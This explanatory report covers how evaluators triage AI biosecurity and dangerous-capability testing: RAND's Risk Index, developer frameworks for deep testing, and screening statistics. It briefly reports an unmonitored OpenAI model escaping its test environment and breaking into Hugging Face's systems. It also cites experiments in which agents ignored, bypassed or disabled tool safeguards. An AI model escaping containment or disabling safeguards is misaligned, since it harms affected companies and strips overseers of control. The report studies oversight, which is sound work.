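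The Index reports that over 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight of the 13, are open source. This is partly a result of the method, since a tool that anyone can download should score higher on availability and so is more likely to become Red. The finding therefore doesn't show that open-source tools are more capable of harm than closed ones, but it does mean that developers can't withdraw most of the Red tools.

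### What a Red rating means

Of the 57 finalists, 13 (23%) were Red, 15 (26%) were Amber and 29 (51%) needed no immediate action. RAND describes Red as "high concern" and says Amber tools warrant case-by-case follow-up. Zakaria's slides use the milder labels "Recommended action" for Red and "Consider action" for Amber.

The milder labels fit the evidence better. The Index was meant to help evaluators decide which tools to examine in greater depth, for instance by running them on a computer, but "high concern" could easily sound like the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Zakaria recommends urgent evaluations and red-teaming of the priority tools, which would make little sense if the Red rating had already established whether they were dangerous. A deep test might find that a Red tool performs much worse than its developers claimed, or that it works only for people who could have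 managed without it.

A Red rating also doesn't mean that a tool does more harm than good. Zakaria lists cost–benefit analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack, and how) among the ways to improve future assessments. A Red tool may be valuable for designing vaccines, and an evaluator would have to weigh that benefit before recommending any restriction.

The assessors saw no reason for immediate action on the 29 tools at the bottom, based on the evidence they had in 2025. This does not mean the tools passed a safety test, and later work by a tool's developers or users could change the assessment. The colours also don't show how often a screen of this kind passes a dangerous tool.

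### Other ways to rank the same tools

In February 2026 RAND published another method, a risk-scoring tool for AI-enabled biological design tools. According to a summary in Think Tank Weekly, its two axes are the severity of a biological change and the capability an actor needs to make it. Severity plays a role similar to misuse-relevant capability in the Index. The second axis measures whether people could accomplish anything with a tool, while the Index's availability criterion covers whether they can obtain it.

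Posting Tool A's weights online doubled its availability rating, but if only an experienced protein engineer can prepare the inputs and interpret the results, the release made it usable by only a small group. The release would affect its position much less in a ranking based on required skill. But that ranking could understate the danger from skilled people, who are the most likely to succeed with such a tool. Evaluators should give more weight to the skill a tool demands if they are mainly worried about novices, and less if they are worried about states or professional laboratories.

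In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues set testing priorities by the size of the possible harm. They would test first for capabilities that could enable, speed up or simplify the creation of something transmissible enough to cause a pandemic in people, or a similar event in animals or plants. Toxins and pathogens that don't spread from person to person can injure large groups, but their harm is self-limiting. Pannu and colleagues accept that this order reverses normal biosafety practice, which gives more attention to common accidents with smaller consequences. They defend it because testing takes a lot of effort and nobody can evaluate a model for every possible misuse.

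Their second recommendation is to test for capabilities instead of checking models against a list of dangerous pathogens. Modern biotechnology can combine parts of different organisms, so a model could help create something dangerous that appears on no list. Pannu and colleagues also worry that a list gives its users a false sense of security and makes them less alert to new risks. Lists do have the advantage of a clear boundary, and governments still need them to control who may possess an organism.

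They would also avoid building evaluations around particular threat scenarios, because they consider it futile to predict exactly how a terrorist or a hostile state would misuse biology. This seems to conflict with Musheno's advice that an evaluation should specify the attacker and the harmful outcome, but the two recommendations are compatible if evaluators apply them at different stages. Broad capabilities are a better basis for choosing tools, because choosing by scenario could miss a tool whose misuse nobody had foreseen. Once a tool is chosen, its test results mean little without some idea of who would use it and what they would still lack.

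The Index covers eight categories, while Pannu and colleagues would put nearly all of the early testing effort into a few capabilities that cut across them. They would therefore move an Amber tool with some bearing on pandemics ahead of a Red tool whose worst plausible misuse was local. Early tests under this approach may find little, because they judged that only one of the worrying capabilities they list as examples had been fully realised and scientifically validated, though several others were under development. Their priorities therefore make most sense for tests that evaluators repeat as the tools improve.

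Pannu and colleagues also want models to be evaluated before deployment, while there is still time to add safeguards. The Index could rarely help with such early evaluation because it found most of its tools through publications, and by then many were already available.

A fourth scheme, in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, combines capability, accessibility and potential consequences. It puts the design of genetic circuits in a moderate tier, because such designs need much more integration before they could be dangerous, and the screening of molecular libraries in a low tier, because the risk is indirect. The paper presents its tiers as a heuristic for coordinating governance, not as a validated scoring system. Document-based rankings in general warrant that same level of confidence. Evaluators have a better reason to test a tool that several of these rankings put near the top,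 though the rankings may all rely on the same published papers and so share the same mistakes.

### Automating the first screen

A one-off ranking quickly goes out of date in this field. Most of the 57 finalists had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and all eight categories were growing rapidly. RAND is therefore developing the Risk Index Observatory, a continuously updated successor that would automate much of the early work.

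RAND plans for the Observatory to eventually search the web automatically and detect new biological tools in near real time. The language model that reviews documents would then flag priority tools for the experts, and each tool would be assessed for its capabilities, accessibility and potential for misuse. RAND also wants to use the results to identify sectors and regions that need closer attention, and to give governments early warning of new high-risk capabilities.

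The language model would take over the least visible part of the original Index, in which the team cut 1,131 tools to 367. Suppose that developers release 300 new tools in a year and RAND's experts have time to review 30. The model would then have to place every worrying tool in its top 30. If it ranked one 40th, no expert would review it. RAND calls the pipeline semi-automated, which leaves room for the experts to also check a few low-ranked tools at random and learn what kinds of mistakes the model makes.

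RAND could test the model on the Index itself by giving it the descriptions of the 57 finalists and checking whether it sends the 13 Red tools to the experts. If it didn't, the model wouldn't be ready, but success would be weaker evidence, because the model's choices could match those of people who had read similar documents even if both had misidentified the dangerous tools. The sample is also small, and because the team chose the tools for variety, it contains few of the near-duplicates that the model would encounter in practice.

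The second part of the project is a calculator for developers. A developer would enter a model's characteristics and the planned form of release, and get a risk estimate and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. The calculator is closer to what Pannu and colleagues want, because developers can use it before deciding whether to publish the weights. RAND stresses that the result is not a safety certificate. It will depend on the developer's own answers, so it can miss the same things as a document review. The public will see only summaries of the Observatory's findings, and trusted governments will receive the detailed assessments.

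### When agents operate the tools

The Index scores tools one at a time. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum warned that combining them with AI agents may create capabilities not apparent when evaluators test either alone. Zakaria had already noted that the risk changes when a biological tool is connected to a general-purpose model or built into an automated system.

The Forum describes two dangers from AI agents. Agents may lower the barriers to entry by choosing a suitable tool, preparing its inputs and explaining its results for someone who couldn't do this alone. They may also raise the ceiling of harm by helping experts coordinate tools in ways that would be difficult by hand. The first danger doesn't depend on new biology. If a tool seemed a low priority in 2025 because few people could operate it, agents could make it a higher priority without any change to its code.

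AI agents particularly affect rankings based on skill. RAND's February 2026 scoring method uses the capability an actor needs as one of its two axes, but how much a person needs depends on the help available, which changes whenever a better agent comes out. The availability rating is also less stable. The Forum thinks agents may increasingly be able to approximate restricted tools from public sources. Safeguards built into individual tools may also provide less protection, because recent experiments noted by the Forum suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them.

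The Forum's brief is preliminary. It draws on the views of experts, many of whom work at the companies that build the agents, and most of its warnings are about what may happen. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026) provides some direct evidence. Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND tested agents based on seven leading language models, first on choosing biological tools and then on operating two of them.

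Many of the models scored at or near 80% when the questions asked which tool performed a given function, in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. All seven did worse when the questions described a realistic biological design task and they had to work out what kind of tool it needed. Some of the closed models refused many of these questions, or an external filter blocked them, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

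In the second part, the agents had to find their way around a tool's code, recognise what information they needed and perform basic operations. They often succeeded, but most did not do so every time, and success depended on the protein involved. Failures often came from mistakes in handling data or in working without supervision. Giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably help, so even a user with deep knowledge might struggle to predict which instructions would work.

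These were simple tasks, and Lee and colleagues conclude only that agents can manage many of the first steps and that more targeted testing is warranted. An agent's unreliability matters less in a short task than in a long one. Suppose a job has four independent steps and the agent can't retry. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the job about 41% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish it about 81% of the time. A modest improvement in the agent can therefore make a large difference to what it can do with the same tools. At either level of reliability, an agent that notices its errors and tries again would finish more often.

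Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer for *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that he expects it will soon be normal to send biological questions to an agent, which will call on a suite of narrow tools and explain the results in everyday language. If he is right, a ranking of individual tools will cover less and less of what people use.

Testing every combination is impractical. The 57 finalists form 1,596 possible pairs and the 367 shortlisted tools form 67,161, and larger groups or different agents would add more combinations. It would be more practical to treat skill with biological tools as a property of the agent and test each new leading model on a small, varied set of tools. Evaluators could then review the tool rankings again when results improved sharply. The Index favors variety, which makes 13 a poor count of risky tools but would help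 in choosing such a set.

Researchers have started to build tests of this kind. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* benchmarks how well an agent uses several specialised biological models within one protein design workflow. The Frontier Model Forum wants evaluations to also test whether agents can reconstruct or modify biological tools, including tools from which developers have deliberately removed some capability. It considers some developers of leading general-purpose models well placed to do this work. These developers control the agents and can monitor how the agents use other software, but they cannot monitor the wider supply of biological tools.

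### Has anyone tested the Red tools in depth?

Zakaria called for urgent testing in January 2026. Neither Zakaria's slides nor RAND's account of the Observatory reports a deep test of any of the 13 tools, so they don't show how many of the Red ratings such testing would confirm. A related study from the same institution, by Lee and colleagues, mainly measured the agents, and an agent's failure to run a tool reveals little about what a specialist could do with it.

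One reason for the delay may be that red-teaming such tools is dangerous, which led Halstead to prefer starting with the literature. Evaluators can still learn something from safer substitutes. In one case study, Lee and colleagues tested whether agents could complete a design task by having them redesign a harmless fluorescent protein. Evaluators could use the same approach to check whether a Red tool performs as well as its developers claim, but they would not learn whether good performance on a harmless protein carries over to the capability for which the tool was rated Red.

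## When does a developer move its own model from quick tests to deep ones?

For each new version of its model, a developer must decide whether to rely on automated tests or bring in experts, which may delay the release. Several developers have written rules for this decision, some based on numbers that an outsider could check and others on a committee's judgement.

### A rule for developers behind the frontier

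The most explicit rule is in a template. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for companies whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. Such a company can rely on low-cost tests as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below a general capability threshold on every benchmark in a list that covers, for example, question-answering, mathematics and programming.
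- The model scores below separate "pre-hazard" thresholds on cheap benchmarks for weapons-related biology, cyberattacks and automated AI research.
- The developer has not specially trained the model on chemical or biological data, beyond what a typical language model sees.

If any one of these fails, the developer begins fuller evaluation. METR leaves the cut-offs blank for each developer to fill in but gives reference scores. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and the older GPT-4o 57.4%. Developers should set the hazard cut-offs well below the scores of both the experts and the reference models, because METR regards simple benchmarks as only a rough proxy for risky capabilities.

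Suppose a company fills in three of the blanks and tests two versions of an invented model called Heron.

| Test | Cut-off | Heron 1 | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 80% | 74% | 78% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 65% | 58% | 63% |
| Laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | 50% | 41% | 52% |

Heron 1 scores below every cut-off, so the quick tests are enough. Heron 2 is below both general cut-offs, but its laboratory score of 52% is two points over that test's cut-off, so the company has to evaluate it fully. That score is 27 points below that of human experts, so the full evaluation may well find nothing alarming. The rule allows some false alarms so that full evaluations start early. If the company had instead fine-tuned Heron 1 on a large collection of protein sequences, the third condition would have failed and Heron 1 would have needed a full evaluation despite its low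 scores.

After the first full evaluation, the company must run another for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last model it fully evaluated. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a method that gets the same result from half the operations doubles the effective compute of a given training run. The company must also repeat the evaluation at least every six months to catch improvements made after training.

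Suppose the company fully evaluates Heron 2 in January. In March it trains Heron 3 with twice as many operations, and its engineers estimate that new methods make each operation worth 1.5 times as much. Effective compute has tripled, so the next full evaluation can wait until July. If the engineers had estimated the gain from the new methods at 2 instead of 1.5, effective compute would have quadrupled and the evaluation would be due at once. Nobody can measure that gain very precisely, so the rule leaves a developer some room to delay an evaluation by choosing a low estimate. The rule does stop a developer from avoiding a full evaluation by scaling up in small steps, because it compares each new model with the last one that was fully evaluated, not with the last release. Two successive doublings therefore trigger a new evaluation.

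The full evaluation starts with tasks that any dangerous model would have to be able to do. The company then tries to show that its model can't do them even after serious elicitation, including fine-tuning on harmful tasks and having several copies work together. An internal committee and an outside organisation decide which dangerous capabilities they can rule out. Since the company publishes its benchmark scores with each release, outsiders can check whether it moved to full evaluation when it should have.

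METR suggests setting the general capability threshold behind the best models of early 2024, but by late 2026 many companies nowhere near the frontier will have passed that point. If a company moves the reference date forward, being below the threshold is reassuring only if the best models at the new date are not yet dangerous. In April 2025, OpenAI still judged that its most advanced models could not pose severe biological or cyber risks, even without safeguards. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. A model slightly weaker than the best of 2026 could be quite dangerous, so a company that updates the threshold should tie it to the last generation that passed a deep test.

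### Multiples of compute at the largest companies

METR's two triggers also appeared in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had built up. These triggers were public and numerical, but the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement on whether the model was still short of a dangerous threshold. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, so the old triggers may no longer apply.

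Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company calls these tests early-warning evaluations because they are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level, and it sets the alert scores itself.

The score that triggers deep testing has to be below the danger level by at least as much as the developer expects its models to improve between quick tests. If danger begins at a score of 70 and models gain 4 points a month, a developer that tests every three months needs a trigger of 58 or lower. With a trigger of 65, a model could score 64, avoid deep testing, and be past 70 two months later. This assumes steady progress, and a sudden jump in capability could use up the whole margin between two tests.

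### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) splits testing much as METR's template does, but leaves more to judgement. Its scalable evaluations are automated tests of proxies for a dangerous capability. Its deep dives are the costly follow-up: expert red-teaming, laboratory studies, or assessments by independent evaluators.

Every covered model gets the scalable evaluations before release. The framework covers four kinds of case:

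- frontier models that OpenAI plans to release
- AI agents that substantially extend what the best systems can do, even if only employees use them
- existing models whose conditions of use change significantly, for example because OpenAI releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune them
- small updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

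For each scalable evaluation, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The framework doesn't list these scores. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has or hasn't crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deep dive to get more evidence. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

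So no score obliges OpenAI to test a model in depth. The group can also treat a model as dangerous without waiting for deep testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, reports that the company has done this when it couldn't rule out that a model had reached a new threshold. This saves expert time when the quick tests are alarming and the safeguards are ready, but legitimate users get a more restricted model than the evidence may justify.

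A good reason to let a committee decide, rather than a fixed score, is that a committee can take account of a badly run test or a benchmark whose answers have leaked into the training data. But the committee belongs to the company that wants to release the model, and outsiders can't tell whether it made an exception without seeing the indicative thresholds. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests and its reasons for major releases, though it may redact them. Readers can therefore assess the argument for a decision, but they won't know what result would have led to the opposite one.

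A developer also has to judge a model's capabilities before testing it, and OpenAI got this wrong in 2026. In July a model that OpenAI didn't plan to release escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring wasn't running on the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. This was a failure of monitoring rather than capability testing, but both depend on guessing in advance which models deserve attention. Under the 2025 framework, a model that OpenAI doesn't plan to release is covered during development only if OpenAI's own forecasts suggest a severe risk or the model counts as a significant agent.

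### What has changed since August 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises an approach that builds on the existing text and goes beyond it. OpenAI had already required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its earlier models. This capability threshold is a simpler trigger than a committee's forecast, though someone still has to judge whether an unfinished model is as capable as Sol.

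The later documents move the checks earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, though the company was still working on a framework to codify this. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal use and public release as separate stages. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a review before the model moves to the next stage. Outside parties also test the most capable models before release. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had promised independent capability testing only where it thought a release warranted it and the testing was available and feasible.

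None of this puts a public number on the step from quick to deep tests. OpenAI has since proposed something closer to one, for a related purpose. As Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports, the company wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building anything more powerful. It suggests perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as a common measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token that actually came next, the perplexity over N tokens is

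exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and strong models don't bunch together near a maximum score of 100%. Developers would have to agree on the same text and correct for differences in how models divide it into tokens. As a trigger for deep testing, perplexity has the same weakness as training compute, because it measures general ability, and a model that has just learned to use hacking tools may predict ordinary text no better than before.

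### A model that went from quick tests to deep ones

GPT-6 Astra is an example of how OpenAI responds when quick tests give a strong alarm. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that after preliminary evaluations it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The trigger was a judgement that the evidence no longer excluded the danger, rather than a published score.

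OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test built on known software flaws. A perfect score is hard to interpret because the model may be far better than the test can measure, or it may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI was worried that Astra might have seen the answers, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

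OpenAI also ran expert-led assessments against a browser and an operating system that their makers had hardened against attack. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company concluded on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold and released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

The deep tests removed most of the doubt left by the benchmark. If Astra had merely memorised old flaws, it should have struggled with the new ones, but it didn't. OpenAI had also tightened security in early August, before it had the final result, so the weeks of testing carried less risk than under the old controls. But *Path to Astra* doesn't identify the experts or explain what result would have cleared the model. Astra is also an easy case, because a perfect score on a hacking benchmark would worry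 any committee. It shows little about how OpenAI treats a model that scores just under an indicative threshold.

### When can an earlier model's results stand in for new ones?

Developers release many models that differ only slightly from one they have already tested. Repeating a trial with volunteers for each of them would waste the time of the people who run such trials, so most policies allow some reuse of earlier results. Under METR's template, a company can sometimes argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing its general capabilities with those of a model that has already been evaluated. Similarly, under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if a model did not cross the High threshold, the level below Critical, then fine-tuned, distilled or compressed versions of it ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

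The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments through which developers can show that they comply with the AI Act, turns this into a formal test. For a given risk, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable. One benefit is that it doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk. Appendix 2.2 of the Code's safety chapter sets three conditions:

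- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on good lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the rule to its Model Reports, which set out its risk assessments under the Code. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exemption reduces paperwork but doesn't depend on the older model's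 risk, even though people may go on using that model. OpenAI may also run lighter tests between full assessments, for instance when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed. These tests help it decide whether the old results still hold.

Test results from one model are the strongest evidence about a new model when the new one is plainly weaker. If experts spent weeks trying to get a strong model to complete a dangerous task and failed, a weaker model of the same kind will probably fail too. This assumes that the stronger model is ahead in every skill that matters, but a model's skills can be uneven. GLM-5.2 matched a later American model in cyber skills than it did in overall capabilities. A developer therefore has to compare the models separately for each danger, as the Code requires. For example, a small model with extra training in biology could be weaker than its reference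 model overall but stronger in biology, which METR's third condition would catch.

Benchmark scores are also poor evidence of similarity once both models are near the maximum. For example, Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench, so its successor can't score higher, however much better it is at hacking. On that benchmark, the successor would always satisfy the Code's second condition. A developer that wants to claim similarity needs a test on which the reference model still fails a fair number of tasks.

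To count as similar to an earlier model, a new model needs similar safeguards as well as similar capabilities. Some models pass an assessment because they can't do much harm, and others, like Astra, because the developer has restricted what people can do with them. OpenAI considers Astra's risk low enough for release because the model refuses most harmful cyber requests, monitors watch what it does, and only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced cyber capabilities at first. A successor with the same capabilities but no monitoring would not be similarly safe, nor would a copy with downloadable weights, since users could remove the refusals.

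Later training can gradually make a model less like the one that experts tested. Suppose a developer releases five updates, each scoring two points higher on a cyber benchmark than the one before. If the developer compares each update only with the previous one, it may dismiss every gain as negligible and never notice that the fifth update scores ten points above the model that experts tested. It should compare each update with the last model that had a deep test, as METR's fourfold rule does.

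New tools can change what a model can accomplish without further training. A language model that could only describe a protein design may be able to produce one when the developer connects it to biological software. OpenAI's 2025 framework accounts for this by bringing a model back for testing when significant new features mean its old report no longer reasonably applies. Whether a feature is "significant" is hard to judge, because one that looks minor to a product team could supply the step the model was missing in a deep test.

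A larger inference budget is the easiest change to overlook, because the weights and tools stay the same. In AISI's cyber tests, success rose steeply with the token budget, so a developer that tested a model in depth at a small budget and then offered customers a much larger one could be relying on results for a far weaker system. It could check this with little effort by rerunning the automated tests at the new budget. If the success rate rises sharply, the earlier deep test no longer supports the claim that the model is safe, and the experts need to repeat at least the tasks the model failed.

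## How many dangerous models does a quick screen miss?

AISI's light tests, OpenAI's automated evaluations and RAND's document reviews are all quick screens, and any of them can miss a dangerous model. How often that happens depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the screen flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless models that it flags. The base rate is the share of models in the pool that are dangerous.

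For real screens, these figures are mostly guesswork. To measure sensitivity, evaluators would have to test many models in depth, including plenty that the screen had cleared, and they use a screen because they can't test that many. An invented example can still show how the three quantities interact.

### An invented pool of 1,000 models

Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, so the base rate is 2%. A screen catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. (All of these numbers are made up.)

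| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Passed | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The screen misses only four dangerous models. But just 14% of the models it flags are dangerous, because the pool holds 49 harmless models for every dangerous one, and a 10% error rate among so many produces a lot of false alarms. With sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the dangerous share of the flagged models is

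sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

If only 5 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, about 4% of the flagged models would be dangerous, compared with two-thirds if 200 were. The same screen could therefore work well on a handful of leading models and give mostly false alarms across hundreds of biological tools.

Suppose the evaluators have time for 13 deep tests, one for each Red tool in the Global Risk Index, and that a deep test always gives the right answer. If they pick 13 of the 114 flagged models at random, they should find about 1.8 dangerous ones (13 × 16/114), with a one-in-eight chance of finding none. Without the screen they would expect to find 0.26, so the screen makes each deep test seven times as likely to find a dangerous model. They would still miss about 18 of the 20 dangerous models, four because the screen passed them and about 14 because there was no time to test them.

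All 114 models share the same warning sign, so evaluators can't use it to decide which to test first. The EU's compute threshold, for example, doesn't rank the dozens of models above it. If the sign is a score, evaluators can start with the highest-scoring models, but this works only if higher scores within the flagged group go with greater danger. When most of the group scores close to 100%, the order is nearly random.

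### Adding a second check

Suppose the evaluators run a second quick check on the 114 flagged models. It catches 75% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first screen's. It keeps 12 of the 16 dangerous models and about 10 of the 98 harmless ones, leaving about 22 models. Running 13 deep tests on models drawn from this group finds about 7 dangerous models, up from 1.8 without the second check.

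The improvement is large because each independent flag multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous. Those odds are 1 to 49 before any screening. The first flag multiplies them by 8 (80% divided by 10%) and the second by 7.5, which raises them to 60 to 49, slightly better than even.

The second check misses four more dangerous models. They are among the 92 models that the first screen flagged but the second check did not. About 4% of these 92 are dangerous, almost ten times the rate among models that the first screen passed. Evaluators should therefore test these 92 later rather than clear them.

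The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the two checks make errors independently. Among harmless models, a false alarm on one check must not make a false alarm on the other more likely, and the same must hold for misses among dangerous models. Suppose instead that both checks partly reward general ability, so they tend to flag the same capable but harmless models. The second check still raises 98 false alarms across the whole pool, so evaluators could not detect the problem from its error rates alone. But 49 of those false alarms now fall on models that the first screen had already flagged. This leaves 61 models after both checks, and 13 deep tests find 2.6 dangerous ones instead of 7.

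Real warning signs overlap in a similar way. A larger training run tends to raise a model's scores on most benchmarks, so high compute and a high biology score are partly the same evidence. Document reviews that rely on the same papers also overlap.

### Testing models that the screen passed

Evaluators can look for misses by testing some unflagged models in depth. Suppose they choose 30 at random and find nothing dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous models among the unflagged were r, the chance of 30 clean results would be (1 − r)^30, which falls to 5% when r is about 9.5%. So, at the usual 95% confidence, a rate of up to about 10% is still possible. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean tests.)

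An upper bound of about 10% after 30 clean tests is very weak. In the invented pool, 10% of the unflagged models would be 89 models, but only four unflagged models are dangerous. Thirty random tests would find none of the four 87% of the time, so a clean result would hardly help distinguish a good screen from a mediocre one. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 clean tests, far more than anyone has the resources to run. If deep tests catch only 80% of dangerous models, the bound after 30 clean tests rises from about 10% to 12%.

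A few random checks are still worth doing, because if they turn up even one dangerous model, the evaluators could find out why the screen passed it and look for others like it. They would probably catch more by picking models just below the cut-off, or ones with unusual training data, than by picking at random, but they couldn't use those results to estimate the miss rate for the whole pool.

### How much do cheap tests have in common?

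Benchmarks overlap in what they measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and calculated the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This measure of general ability accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. Scores on many benchmarks that developers present as safety tests rose with it, and scores on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, tracked it strongly. Benchmark scores also correlated with training compute. MT-Bench, which scores how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 79% with general ability and 80% with compute.

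These models were old and ranged from half a billion parameters to well over 70 billion. With a range that wide, scores on almost any two tests will correlate, because the big models will beat the tiny ones on both. The correlation should be weaker among models that have all passed the same cut-off, so the 2024 figures probably overstate how well general ability would sort a shortlist.

Newer work finds less agreement. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave and found that the benchmarks ranked the models differently, with a median correlation of only 0.22. The scoring method also mattered a lot. One of the three, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether a record of an agent's actions is safe. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe ones correlated at 0.66 to 0.82 with MMLU, a general knowledge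 test, but accuracy on safe records alone correlated at only 0.04 to 0.32. A third scoring method, F1, gives no credit for recognising safe records, and under it five models did worse than a rule that calls everything unsafe. An institute that used F1 to judge its own screen could also end up rewarding false alarms.

R-Judge tests judgement rather than dangerous capability. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, come closer to the question by testing 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks. They measured each model's hazardous knowledge using multiple-choice questions, how well it resisted repeated attempts to get around its safeguards, and how usable its harmful answers were when it gave any. Across the models, the correlations between these results ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and models that resisted well gave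 no less usable answers when their safeguards failed.

Weakly related tests are good candidates for a second check in triage because each adds new information. But a knowledge benchmark used alone is then a poor guide to results on the other tests. Twelve models are also very few for estimating a correlation. The study used only text, so it shows how quick tests relate to each other, not to laboratory results.

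*FUSE* also shows how fixed cut-offs can mislead. Jin and colleagues used a language model to mark the answers and compared its marks with those of three experts. The model ranked the answers in roughly the same order as the experts, but its marks averaged 24 points higher for resistance and 18 points higher for harm on a 100-point scale. An institute that based its cut-offs on expert marks but used a language model as the marker would overrate the safeguards, causing misses, and overrate the harmfulness of the answers, causing false alarms. The researchers therefore use the automated marks only to rank models.

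There is less evidence for biological outputs. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites SPIKE-Bench, a test in which a language model's refusals were a poor predictor of how risky its protein sequences would be. A screen based on refusals would therefore be an unreliable way to identify models that generate risky sequences.

Developers nevertheless rely on quick comparisons. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that a new coding model performed at or below the level of three similar open models on a set of chemical and biological tests, and acknowledged that the tests were not comprehensive. This result is good evidence that the new model adds little to what people can already download, but weaker evidence that it is harmless, unless someone has tested the other three models in depth.

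Better design could make quick tests more informative. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biology benchmark for AI agents, recommends tasks that match individual steps on a route to harm, and precisely specified human results for comparison. An evaluator could then see which step a model still fails at, and whether people without the model fail there too.

### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

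The best available comparison between benchmarks and a deep test is Active Site's trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 77 novices to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, the volunteers worked through five laboratory tasks without instruction from staff. Together, the tasks modelled the laboratory work of producing a virus, in this case a type used in gene therapy. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

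The main measure was whether a volunteer completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with language models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Their completion rate was also higher at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that model access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance of success) to 2.62.

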